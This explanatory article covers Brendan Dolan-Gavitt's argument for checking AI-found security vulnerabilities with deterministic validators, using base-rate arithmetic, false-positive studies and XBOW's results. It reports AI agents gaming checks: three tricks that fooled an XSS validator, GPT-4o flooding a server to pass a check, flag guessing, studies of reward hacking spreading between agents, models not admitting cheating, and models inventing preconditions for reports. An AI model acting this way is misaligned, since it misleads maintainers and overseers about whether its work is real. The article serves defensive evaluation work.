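# Brendan Dolan-Gavitt on validators and false positives in AI vulnerability hunting

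## Why language models report vulnerabilities that do not exist

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a software-security researcher at the company XBOW, argues that nobody should take a language model's word for it when the model reports a security hole. The model should supply evidence, and ordinary code with no AI in it should check that evidence. The main statement of this view is *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk that Dolan-Gavitt gave on 7 August 2025 at Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference. ("Offsec" is short for offensive security, the practice of attacking systems, usually with permission, to find their weak points.)

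Before joining XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt spent ten years researching software security and AI at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, according to his guest biography for the podcast Smashing Security, *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*. His work from those years includes "Asleep at the Keyboard", a study of the insecure code that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot suggests. XBOW sells the use of agents that attack web applications to find flaws, so it stands to gain if buyers believe that unchecked models are unreliable. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* mistakenly names Dolan-Gavitt as XBOW's leader. Oege de Moor leads the company, and its staff list gave Dolan-Gavitt's post as AI researcher.

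A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid, and an exploit is a concrete input or program that uses one. An agent is a language model that runs commands and sends requests in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. A false positive is an agent's report of a vulnerability that does not exist. A false negative is a real vulnerability that the agent misses or that a later check wrongly rejects. The base rate is the share of examined places that contain a real vulnerability. A validator is a separate check that accepts or rejects an agent's claim, and Dolan-Gavitt wants validators made of ordinary code wherever possible.

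### The flood at curl in 2025

curl is a free tool for moving data across the internet, and a great deal of other software depends on it. Since 2019 the project had run a bug bounty, a programme in which an organisation invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for pay. The bounty had turned up 81 genuine security problems and paid out more than $90,000. By July 2025 the project's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was nonetheless wondering whether to stop paying. About a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine.

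The curl project was getting about two reports a week, though eight had come in during the week before the post. Three or four members of the seven-person team read each report, and each reader spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A bogus report could therefore take the team between an hour and a half and twelve hours in total. Stenberg noted that some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

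The 5% figure doesn't measure how often language models are wrong, because most of the bad submissions were not recognisably the work of AI, and Stenberg complained of "human slop" as well. The episode does show that false positives burden maintainers, who lose a day to a report that took the sender a minute. In January 2026, curl closed its bounty, according to the software vendor Drata (2026). *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering model-found bugs, reports that the bounty company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March because AI-assisted submissions had overwhelmed the people who sort them. The reports reaching curl improved later in 2026.

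### The base-rate argument

XBOW warns in its abstract for the talk that simply asking models to identify vulnerabilities produces "a deluge of false positives". Dolan-Gavitt begins his explanation with arithmetic that applies to any detector, with or without AI.

The argument assumes that someone examines a very large number of places in software, such as functions, web pages or input fields, that very few of them hold a real vulnerability, and that the model sometimes reports a flaw in a sound place. True alarms can't outnumber the few real flaws, but false alarms increase with the number of sound places examined. Most of the model's alarms will therefore be false unless it very rarely errs on sound places.

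The talk makes the point with a medical test that comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 100 of them are ill, and 99 of those test positive. Of the 999,900 who are healthy, 1%, or 9,999 people, also test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are right, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

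The example is much older than the talk. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) used the same numbers to explain why intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer system for signs of attack, overwhelm their operators with alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits such a system's performance.

The same sum for software looks like this, with figures invented for the purpose. A program has 10,000 places where a flaw might be, and 10 of them hold a real one. A model catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound places. It raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports are real. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of real flaws that the model catches and *f* the share of sound places that it wrongly flags, then

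share of alarms that are real = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result of this formula depends almost entirely on *f*. A model that caught all 10 flaws instead of 9 would add one true alarm, but there would still be 500 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or roughly one wrong verdict per 1,100 sound places.

Running a language model repeatedly increases the number of false positives. The model gives different answers on different runs, so a searcher who wants to miss nothing will run it many times. In the security company Semgrep's tests for *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), three identical runs on one application returned 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which overlapped only in part. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the sound places in a program on each run, and its errors on different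 runs were independent, it would flag 64% of those places at least once in 20 runs. Real errors are surely less independent than that, but false positives would still accumulate. This is one reason why a company that repeatedly runs its agents on a target needs an automated check on their findings.

### Where the individual errors come from

The arithmetic explains why errors swamp the true findings. It has nothing to say about why a model makes any particular error.

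One cause is that models match patterns. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a model as producing the most plausible explanation given earlier examples. The post is undated, and XBOW's *LLM Security* index credits it to Albert Ziegler, the company's head of AI, rather than to Dolan-Gavitt. SQL injection, for example, is a flaw in which text typed by a user reaches the database as a command. If a server's response resembles those in past write-ups of SQL injection, the model may report that flaw without having shown that any command got through. Semgrep's reviewers saw something similar in source code, where the model often proposed securing database queries that were already safe.

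*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. In C++, the word "new" allocates memory. A model-based detector mistook a variable named "new" for freshly allocated memory and warned that the memory might be missing. Li and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by cause. They attributed 43 of its 103 false warnings to mistaking harmless code for dangerous code, and another 20 to failing to follow the program from one function into the next. For instance, the agent detected that a function exited early without releasing some memory, but did not detect that the calling function would release it.

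Plausible errors can also survive a lot of scrutiny. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would have let an attacker decrypt messages. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Models also tend to report vulnerabilities when someone asks for them. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, an essay based on experience with such reports, describes models that invent preconditions so that they have something to report. The resulting report is correct only if the attacker already holds some power that the software's designers never meant to defend against, which leaves little to attack. The essay's author sees this most often when someone explicitly asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious problems. This is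 one person's impression and comes with no count, but it is consistent with how models are often instructed. Semgrep's prompt, for example, told the agents that the code was already known to contain several vulnerabilities of a given type and asked them to find them all. An agent that treated this as true had no reason to report that it found nothing.

A model that can run commands to test its ideas can still report a vulnerability that does not exist. Dolan-Gavitt raises the hope that such testing would prevent these errors, then describes a case in which it did not. Every Unix-like machine keeps a list of its user accounts in a file known as the password file. Testers like to use this file as proof, because someone who can read it on another person's server has got past a barrier. An agent tried to do this but misplaced the quotation marks in its command. Those marks separate the part that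 the agent's own computer should carry out from the part that it should pass along as plain text, so the agent's machine opened its own password file and printed it. The agent mistook this for the target's file and reported a vulnerability.

The command ran and the file was real, so this was not a hallucination in the usual sense. But these files look much alike across machines, and the agent still had to interpret the output. Letting a model run commands gives it better evidence, but the same model still has to interpret it.

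### How often the models are wrong

The arithmetic in the base-rate argument is correct, but whether it is a serious problem for a given model depends on *f*, which the argument doesn't establish. The 1% in the medical test and the 5% above are both illustrative figures.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models of early 2026 whether each of 150 functions in C, Java and Python was vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the vulnerable functions and 43% of the sound ones. Roughly seven in ten of its alarms were right, because about half the functions in the test were vulnerable. At the same rates, it would raise about 9 true alarms and 4,300 false ones in the hypothetical program with 10 flaws in 10,000 places.

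There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Dahiya and colleagues were promoting their own security model, which came out best, flagging 9.7% of sound functions. Their test also required a verdict on every function, whereas an agent searching a program reports only what it thinks is a flaw. Li and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex search 24 open-source projects and modules, about 25 million lines of code in all, for one type of flaw in each. Claude Code raised 131 warnings and Codex 44, whereas an agent that flagged one sound line in a thousand would have raised about 25,000.

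The useful figure for searches of this kind is the share of reports that turn out to be false, which is also what maintainers experience. (Many studies confusingly call this the false-positive rate as well.) In a September 2025 study, Semgrep had Claude Code and Codex search 11 large open-source Python web applications, and its researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand. They judged 86% of Claude Code's reports and 82% of Codex's to be false. Only 2 of Claude Code's 38 SQL injection reports were real. Many reports that one user could access another's records looked correct when read, and the researchers had to test most of them to be certain. Semgrep sells a conventional scanner, and its prompt probably raised these percentages by assuring the agents that flaws existed.

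The newer versions that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 differed widely. On the same projects, 103 of Claude Code's 131 warnings were false (79%), against 9 of Codex's 44 (20%). Codex labelled the warnings, including its own, which may have biased the comparison, but the researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. Codex used its tools about 32 times for every warning it raised and Claude Code about 21 times, and the researchers suggest that the extra checking explains part of the gap. CodeQL, a widely used scanner of the older, rule-based kind, did no better than Claude Code, as 86% of its sampled warnings on the C and C++ projects were false. PentesterLab (2026), summarising an account by two bug-bounty hunters of the bot they had built, also reports a high false share, roughly 80% of the bot's raw findings.

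The lowest false-positive rate comes from Anthropic's report on its own model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects by Claude Mythos Preview, which had not then been released to the public. The model listed 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587, so a little over 9% were false. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay responding to an earlier and smaller batch of reviewed findings, had objected that outsiders could not tell how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. The larger batch only partly resolves this objection, because it leaves out everything the model rated less serious and most of what it rated high or critical.

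Even so, 9% is far below 86%. By the formula, a model that caught 9 of the 10 flaws in the invented program would have to flag only about one sound place in 10,000 to reach a false share of 9%. The real base rate in those projects is unknown and may well be higher, which would make 9% easier to reach. Dolan-Gavitt used the medical test to show that a test for something rare must be extremely accurate, and at least one model now seems to come near that accuracy for serious flaws in open-source code. The talk allowed for this possibility, since Dolan-Gavitt wrote on the closing slide that models "cannot (yet)" be trusted to validate their own findings, whereas Ziegler wrote that the limitation "isn't fixable by making the model smarter".

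## How a validator checks a claimed exploit

Dolan-Gavitt calls the use of ordinary code to check an agent's evidence "deterministic validation." The agent can search for a vulnerability by any method, but to claim one, it must submit a particular kind of evidence, such as a web address or a short script. The agent's explanation of why the flaw is real does not affect the result.

XBOW uses the word "validator" more broadly. Its June 2025 post *The Road to Top 1* describes validators as "automated peer reviewers", some of which use a language model. A year later, XBOW (2026) described most of its checks as deterministic. The exceptions include checks for complex business-logic vulnerabilities, which let someone break an application's own rules, for example by reading another user's private records.

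The method depends on the flexibility of agents. Conventional web scanners replay stored attack strings and look for familiar patterns in the responses. Jaswal and Baghel (2026), who introduce their own web-testing agent in *AWE*, point out that these scanners can't compose a new attack when an application filters its input in an unusual way. Demanding a specific proof from such a scanner would be useless if its stored strings didn't happen to produce one. An agent can work out what the proof should look like for each application. If the application expects input in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, the agent can encode its attack to match, even if the people who wrote the validator never thought of base64.

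Dolan-Gavitt gave another example in an interview, Day One's *How AI Pen Testing Actually Works (and Where It Breaks)* (2026). An agent found a flaw in a mapping application that let it read any file on the server, but the faulty component could return only images. The agent had the server encode its password file as an image, then wrote a program to turn the grey pixels back into text.

### Canaries

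The most robust evidence is a canary, an unguessable string that a tester plants where an attacker should not be able to read it. The validator only has to compare the string the agent submits with the planted one. Dolan-Gavitt also calls the canary a "flag", a term from capture-the-flag contests, where hackers prove they have broken into a system by producing a string hidden inside it.

Where the canary goes depends on the vulnerability. To test whether an outsider can read files or run commands on a server, the tester puts the canary in a file outside the folder the web server publishes. For SQL injection, the tester puts it in the application's database. To test for server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, the tester puts the canary on a second web server attached to the target's internal network. Outsiders can't reach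 that second server directly, so an agent that produces the canary has presumably made the target fetch it.

Software can plant all of these automatically. Business-logic vulnerabilities take manual work because someone has to decide what the application should keep private. The tester then plants canaries in places such as another user's private profile fields or administrator-only pages. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that this works for vulnerabilities that breach confidentiality. A flaw that let an attacker delete records without reading them would not expose a canary.

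Dolan-Gavitt suggests building the canary around a UUID, a standard format for unique identifiers. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024) sets its length at 128 bits. Version 4, the random kind, uses six of these as fixed labels, which leaves 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. An agent that tried a billion values a second for a century would have less than one chance in a billion billion of guessing the right one.

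CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own tests in late 2025 for signs of cheating. It found that all 14 models had tried to guess a flag at least once on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. They usually combined words and clues from the task, and none ever guessed correctly.

An agent can also find a flag written down somewhere else. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench flag in a configuration file accidentally left accessible, and that two OpenAI models had found others in solutions posted online. Generating a new canary for every target keeps it out of posted solutions, but it can still be left in an accessible file. When setting up targets, Dolan-Gavitt also advises changing the default passwords, because otherwise many of the agent's "solves" consist of logging in as the administrator. A canary proves that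 the agent reached a protected place, but only a careful setup makes it likely that the agent got in through a vulnerability.

### Which checks suit which targets

Dolan-Gavitt sorts validators by whether the target's owner has to cooperate and whether a person has to set up the check by hand. Cooperation is easy to get for open-source software, because testers can install a copy and act as its owner. Testers usually can't get it in a bug bounty, where they attack a company's live website from outside.

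| Check | Setup | Owner's cooperation | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries in private or administrator-only parts of an application | By hand | Needed for administrator areas; two ordinary accounts may otherwise be enough | Targeted hunting in one application |
| Canaries in files, databases and internal web servers | Automatic | Needed | Large scans of open-source software |
| Checks for cross-site scripting, open redirects and cache poisoning | Automatic | Not needed | Bug bounties |
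| Heuristic checks for file reading, running commands, SQL injection and SSRF | Automatic | Not needed | Bug bounties, with "somewhat higher FPs" |

"FPs" are false positives. When the tester cannot plant a canary, a heuristic check looks for a typical sign of the flaw instead. Dolan-Gavitt thus concedes in the slides that some of the company's automatic checks are weaker than others, which the talk's title does not suggest.

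### Checks that need no cooperation

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser on a trusted site. The agent gives the validator a web address that is supposed to trigger the flaw, along with the state of a logged-in browser if the flaw appears only after login. The validator opens the address in a headless browser, one that a program controls without a visible window, and checks that a dialog box with the expected message appears on the target's site. If the validator didn't check the site, an agent could pass by running a script on a page of its own. Jaswal and Baghel's system uses a browser check similar to XBOW's.

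An open redirect is a link on a trusted site that can forward visitors to an address the attacker chooses, which is useful for phishing. The evidence is again a web address. The validator checks that this address is on the target's site, opens it, and checks that the browser ends up on a domain XBOW has specified.

Cache poisoning takes more explaining. Many websites keep a cache of finished pages so that the server doesn't have to build the same page for every visitor. When a new request arrives, the cache compares some parts of it with earlier requests and ignores the rest. If an unusual value in one of the ignored parts makes the server return an error, the cache may store that error and give it to everyone who asks for the page. The agent supplies a normal request, the name of the ignored part and the value that causes the error. The validator then takes three steps:

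1. It sends the normal request ten times to learn what the site usually returns, and discards responses that vary.
2. It sends the request with the unusual value and checks that an error comes back.
3. It gets the cache to store the error, sends the request without the unusual value, and checks that the error still comes back.

The first two steps show only that a strange request produces an error for the person who sent it, so the last step checks that other visitors would get the error too. To avoid blocking those visitors, the validator adds a random element to its requests so that the cache stores the test pages separately.

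For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one meant to make the database pause for one second and the other for five. The validator sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. XBOW (2025) describes a case from September in which the validator confirmed that the difference was statistically significant. A single slow response might come from a busy server, and two response times could differ because one request required a harder search. In another case, XBOW compared the timings with those of inputs known to be safe, which helps rule out such explanations.

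Timing checks can also make it hard to confirm a real flaw. XBOW (2025) describes a search in July in which the response times grew in proportion to the requested pauses, as they should when the flaw is real, yet the agent struggled to get the validator to accept the finding. The pauses had to be long enough to stand out statistically but short enough that the validator did not time out. The agent needed several adjustments to meet both conditions, and an agent that stopped sooner might have left a false negative.

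### How strict the check should be

Dolan-Gavitt illustrates the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives with two ways to check for arbitrary file read, a flaw that lets an outsider read any file on a server. The lenient one requires a single web request that returns the server's password file. Because the validator sends the request itself, this check would catch the agent that misplaced its quotation marks and read the password file on its own machine. But it could still accept a page, such as a tutorial, that displays text that looks like a password file.

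The strict design requires a script that takes a file name and returns that file's contents from the server. The validator can choose which file to request, so the agent can no longer pass with one convincing output. This design also produces more false negatives, because an agent may have found a real flaw that exposes only certain files, or may fail to turn a working request into a reliable script.

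The strict design is worse at catching some real flaws, though not all. In the mapping application, a plain request would have returned an image, so a simple search for the text of a password file would have missed it. A script could have included the agent's decoder. But running the agent's script creates a new risk, because the script might read a file from the machine it runs on instead of from the target. The validator has to be able to tell the two apart.

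The number of attempts is a strong reason to prefer strict checks. According to the abstract of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, validators allow an agent to make "arbitrarily many attempts" without adding to the work of human reviewers. In XBOW's scan of open-source applications, agents attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw they were looking for. Suppose that an application is sound and that each attempt has an independent probability *p* of passing the check anyway. The probability of at least one false pass in *n* attempts is

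1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the probability of at least one false positive over 100 attempts is 63%. If *p* is one in a million, it is 0.01%. Across 1,000 sound applications, the first check would wrongly mark about 630 as vulnerable, while the second would probably mark none. A check that seems good enough for a single report can therefore produce too many false positives to be useful in a large search.

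One way to make *p* very small is to test for an effect that only a working exploit could produce. Writing on Hacker News as moyix (2026), Dolan-Gavitt discussed an experiment in which agents had to break out of a JavaScript interpreter that normally could not start other programs or open network connections. The checking program listened for a connection and sent a command that would open one only if the exploit had worked. Dolan-Gavitt called such checks "perfect", in quotation marks, and noted that they take more work to build and don't exist for every type of vulnerability.

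CAISI's logs contain an example of a weaker check. In one test, an agent had to use a known vulnerability to make a server unresponsive. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. The check accepted this because it tested only whether the server was down, which an agent can cause without using the vulnerability.

### Three ways around the XSS check

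In his talk, Dolan-Gavitt calls models "weird little gremlins" and says that cheating is easier than finding an unknown vulnerability. Agents fooled XBOW's XSS validator in three ways.

In the first case, an agent submitted a web address that contained a script. Most addresses tell a browser to fetch a page, but the browser runs this type of script directly, so the expected dialog box appeared without any flaw in the target. The validator had not tested whether the address led to an ordinary web page.

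In another case, XBOW had turned off the same-origin policy in the validator's browser, which stops one site's pages from interfering with another's. An agent found that this let it rewrite the browser's history, which could make a script from elsewhere appear to come from the target. The validator had checked where the script seemed to be running, but not whether the target had served the page.

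The remaining trick exploited a concession XBOW had made to help agents get past firewalls. Many websites sit behind a firewall that blocks common attack strings, including the command that opens a dialog box, so XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's console, a log meant mainly for developers. But a website's own scripts also write to the console, sometimes repeating text that a visitor supplied. The expected message could therefore appear even if no script of the attacker's had run, and the validator did not check whose script wrote it.

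On 24 June 2025, six weeks before the talk, Dolan-Gavitt wrote as moyix that exploits are "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". That is true of a working exploit, but a validator only checks for signs of one, such as a dialog box, a delay or a line in a log, and an agent can produce some of these by other means. The claim holds up best for canaries, which an agent has no realistic chance of guessing.

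The tricks also undermine the assumption of independence in the calculation above. An agent that searches for anything the validator will accept is searching for holes in the validator as well as in the target. A hole may go unnoticed for thousands of attempts, but once an agent finds it, the same trick may work on every target, which an average error rate from early tests would not predict. In CAISI's tests, several models got around the same few checks on known vulnerabilities, so a different model won't necessarily make different mistakes. But a single repair to the validator can remove a whole batch of these errors.

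Errors can also spread directly when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat pass an automated check, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Separate runs with no shared record would avoid this problem.

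How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them find flags in simulated computer systems, a task close to the one XBOW gives its agents. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model examined for cheating had attempted it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating attempts in 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI knew of no attempts that had gone undetected and inflated its published results. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating, because they did not consistently admit it.

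More recently, the security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for cheating as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests, as of December 2026. It gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this cheating was overstepping limits, which would not fool a validator, and agents may behave differently when hunting for vulnerabilities. But if an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each attempt, it would still have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 attempts.

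## What the validated searches found, and what "zero false positives" means

### The Docker Hub search

The main experiment in Dolan-Gavitt's talk was a search of Docker Hub, a public library of software images. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so XBOW could start its own copy of an application, plant canaries in it and let agents attack it without needing anyone's permission.

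To find realistic web applications, XBOW started with about 25 million repositories. Dolan-Gavitt says it ranked them using simple statistics, such as how often people had downloaded an image and when its developers had last updated it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense against it. XBOW could safely trust the model's judgement at this stage because a wrong answer could waste computing time but not create a false report. XBOW tested thousands of applications, according to Dolan-Gavitt's abstract.

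The agents received each application's files, since they find more when they can read the source code. XBOW exposed only the network ports that an application needed, because otherwise the agents tended to break in through internal services that a careful administrator would have closed off. They could have reached a canary that way without finding a flaw in the application. The agents then made 100 attempts on each image at reading files or running commands, 100 at XSS, 100 at SSRF and, if it used a database, 100 at SQL injection.

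By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Of these, 22 had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the slides list another 154 as pending. These add up to 176, perhaps because one report can lead to more than one entry. About 650 further issues had not yet been reported. The abstract gives "over 200 zero days", meaning flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. That figure counts flaws found rather than reported, and it is probably older than the slides, since the conference listing was online by June.

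Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them reports. The maintainers of MapProxy, the mapping application whose flaw returned files as images, had not replied after 90 days.

Reflected XSS, in which the attacker's script travels inside a link that the victim opens, made up 80 of the reports (46%). Stored XSS, in which the site saves the script and serves it to later visitors, made up about 10, and open redirects about 16. XBOW checks all of these by opening a page in a browser. Only a little over a third of the reports concerned flaws that a canary, the strongest check in the talk, can prove, such as those that expose files or internal servers. Most of the rest depend on the kind of browser check that agents had fooled in three ways.

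The slides do not include the number of findings that passed a validator and later turned out to be wrong, so readers cannot calculate a false-positive rate from them. Outsiders have confirmed some findings. The maintainer of Scoold, a question-and-answer application listed in the talk, recalls releasing a patch immediately after receiving XBOW's report.

### What the canaries proved in Redmine and Druid

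Redmine is a project management system in which some projects are private. XBOW's staff planted canaries in it by hand, and an agent found an authorization bypass, a flaw that gives users access their accounts should not have. The canary showed that the agent had read text it had no permission to see. Redmine's security advisories credit XBOW with finding a high-severity flaw that leaked details of private projects, which is probably the same flaw.

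For Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data, XBOW's software planted the canary automatically. Druid has a management proxy, which passes requests on to other parts of the system. The proxy built the addresses for those requests by joining pieces of text, so someone could word a request to make it go to a different server. According to XBOW's *CVE-2025-27888*, the agent first tried parts of Druid that had contained SSRF flaws in the past, but failed, mainly because XBOW's copy did not have those components properly configured. It then guessed that a proxy might exist, received an error message that confirmed this, and varied its attack until one version worked.

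The canary, on an internal web server, showed that Druid had fetched a page for the agent, but not how much harm an attacker could do. Apache rated the flaw medium severity (5.8 out of 10) and noted that an attacker must be logged in to exploit it.

### The HackerOne record

In 2025 XBOW also entered its agents in the bug bounties that HackerOne hosts, where the organisations under attack decide which reports to accept. In June the company announced that it had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking by reputation. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and XBOW published their outcomes:

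| Outcome | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The organisation dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The organisation acknowledged the flaw, but in most cases went no further |
| New | 33 | No verdict yet |
| Pending | 125 | Waiting for the organisation's review |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone else had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The organisation saw no need to act |
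| Not applicable | 36 | Closed as invalid, mostly by XBOW itself |

The table contradicts the same post's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. It shows that 158 reports had no verdict. Of the 886 that did, organisations accepted 49%, closed 23% as duplicates, and marked 245 (28%) as informative or not applicable.

This is still a good record by the standards of the field. HackerOne (2026) announced in April that about 25% of the findings on its platform were confirmed as exploitable. XBOW had 41% of its reports accepted, counting those still awaiting a verdict in the total. The comparison is rough, because an organisation may accept a report without confirming that the flaw is exploitable.

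The record also reflects more than deterministic validation. Some of the validators used a language model, and XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. The larger the share of findings the staff rejected, the more credit they deserve for the record, but XBOW has not published that figure.

### Four meanings of "false positive"

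People use "false positive" for at least four different problems, so the number of false positives among XBOW's 245 informative and not-applicable reports depends on which of those problems count.

The simplest kind of false positive is an exploit that does not work. A validator is meant to exclude these, and a canary in a carefully prepared target does so almost perfectly. Some of the 36 reports marked not applicable may be of this kind, but XBOW withdrew most of them without explaining why.

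Sometimes the exploit works but the software is doing what its makers intended. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of the web application on a home storage device, which often lets its user read any file on the machine by design. An agent that uses this feature to fetch a canary still passes the check. The validator can confirm that the agent reached the string, but not whether the designers meant to forbid this. In Redmine, the person who planted the canaries supplied that information. In an automatic scan of thousands of applications, XBOW had to assume that no application should reveal the planted file.

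The assumption is safer for some kinds of software. In March 2026, Dolan-Gavitt, writing as moyix, agreed that intent matters in many cases but argued that low-level code has a universal fallback: "the intention is to not violate memory safety". Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Hardly any designer wants a program to break this rule, and some tools detect violations automatically.

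A report can also describe a real flaw that the programme does not count. According to XBOW, many of its informative reports went to programmes that excluded flaws in other companies' products or whole types of flaw, such as cache poisoning. A validator that tests the software cannot detect this exclusion, because it is in the programme's written policy. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract the rules from these policies, and made mistakes. One programme removed XBOW because automatic scanners were not allowed. Better reading of the policies would have prevented some of these reports.

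Another 208 reports were duplicates, which described real flaws that were already known. Dolan-Gavitt said there was "not really any way to avoid this" when another researcher reports the same flaw at the same time. Bounty reports are usually confidential, so XBOW had no list to check against. A duplicate is weak evidence in XBOW's favour, since someone else had found the same problem independently.

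"Zero false positives" can therefore mean, at most, that every report comes with a working exploit. Dolan-Gavitt seems to use the phrase this way, because the slide about home storage devices puts "false positive" in quotation marks. But if a vulnerability is something the owner meant to forbid, a report of intended behaviour is false, and it takes up as much of the maintainer's time as any other false report.

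### How close XBOW has come to zero

XBOW's own figures aren't all zero, even in the narrow sense. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor put XBOW's false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability, and said the company had validated every bug it reported to HackerOne.

Eight days after the talk, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compared the company's existing agent with one based on OpenAI's GPT-5, then a new model. In tests for file-reading flaws, 18% of the older agent's findings were false. The GPT-5 agent produced almost twice as many findings, none of them false. The post does not specify whether XBOW counted the false findings before or after validation. If it counted them afterwards, the better model removed errors that the check had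 been letting through. That would make sense, since an imperfect check has fewer chances to fail when the agent submits fewer bad candidates.

The opposite happened with XSS. GPT-5 occasionally produced cases that the validator wrongly accepted, and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that XBOW needed to update its system "to keep up with the model's creativity". So a stronger model may lower the false-positive rate for one type of flaw and raise it for another, and a rate measured with one model may not hold for the next.

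XBOW's marketing sometimes claims zero false positives and sometimes nearly zero. *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives*, a webinar with Dolan-Gavitt and a colleague, claims zero in its title but "near-zero" in its description. The white paper *Autonomous Pentesting at Machine Speed, Without False Positives* makes the stronger claim that validation "eliminates false positives" before they reach the customer.

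The best outside figure for XBOW's false-positive rate comes from a test commissioned by Aikido, which sells a competing tool. The security consultancy Doyensec ran both products on two open-source applications chosen at random from a pool of 442, and two researchers checked every finding by hand. XBOW reported 31 real vulnerabilities with a false-positive rate of 3%, which implies one false report. Aikido's tool found 49, with a rate of 4%. The low figure for XBOW is credible because Aikido had no reason to flatter a competitor. However, one error in 32 reports is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 16%.

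XBOW's later claims are larger but less informative. Its website describes a Fortune 50 company that tested 180 applications in a month and received 1,216 validated findings, but doesn't give the number the customer rejected. XBOW's *Drowning in Findings?* claims more than 14,000 zero-days in total, also without an error count.

### The critics and Dolan-Gavitt's replies

Dolan-Gavitt answered sceptics on Hacker News on 24 June 2025, the day XBOW announced its HackerOne ranking. He replied to the worry that XBOW was adding to the flood of invented reports by saying that "all of the vulnerabilities reported here are real" and that each came with executable proof. XBOW may well have reported no exploits that didn't work, but that doesn't show how many bad findings its reviewers had removed first. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the reports, because XBOW needed each affected company's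 approval to publish them.

Another complaint was that so many of the finds were XSS. Dolan-Gavitt granted that there were "definitely a lot", but attributed this to how common the flaw is and pointed out that many of the other reports were critical. XBOW's figures partly support this. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. But Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW's score reflected a focus on low- and medium-severity issues. Prins said tools like it "excel in volume", but not yet in business impact.

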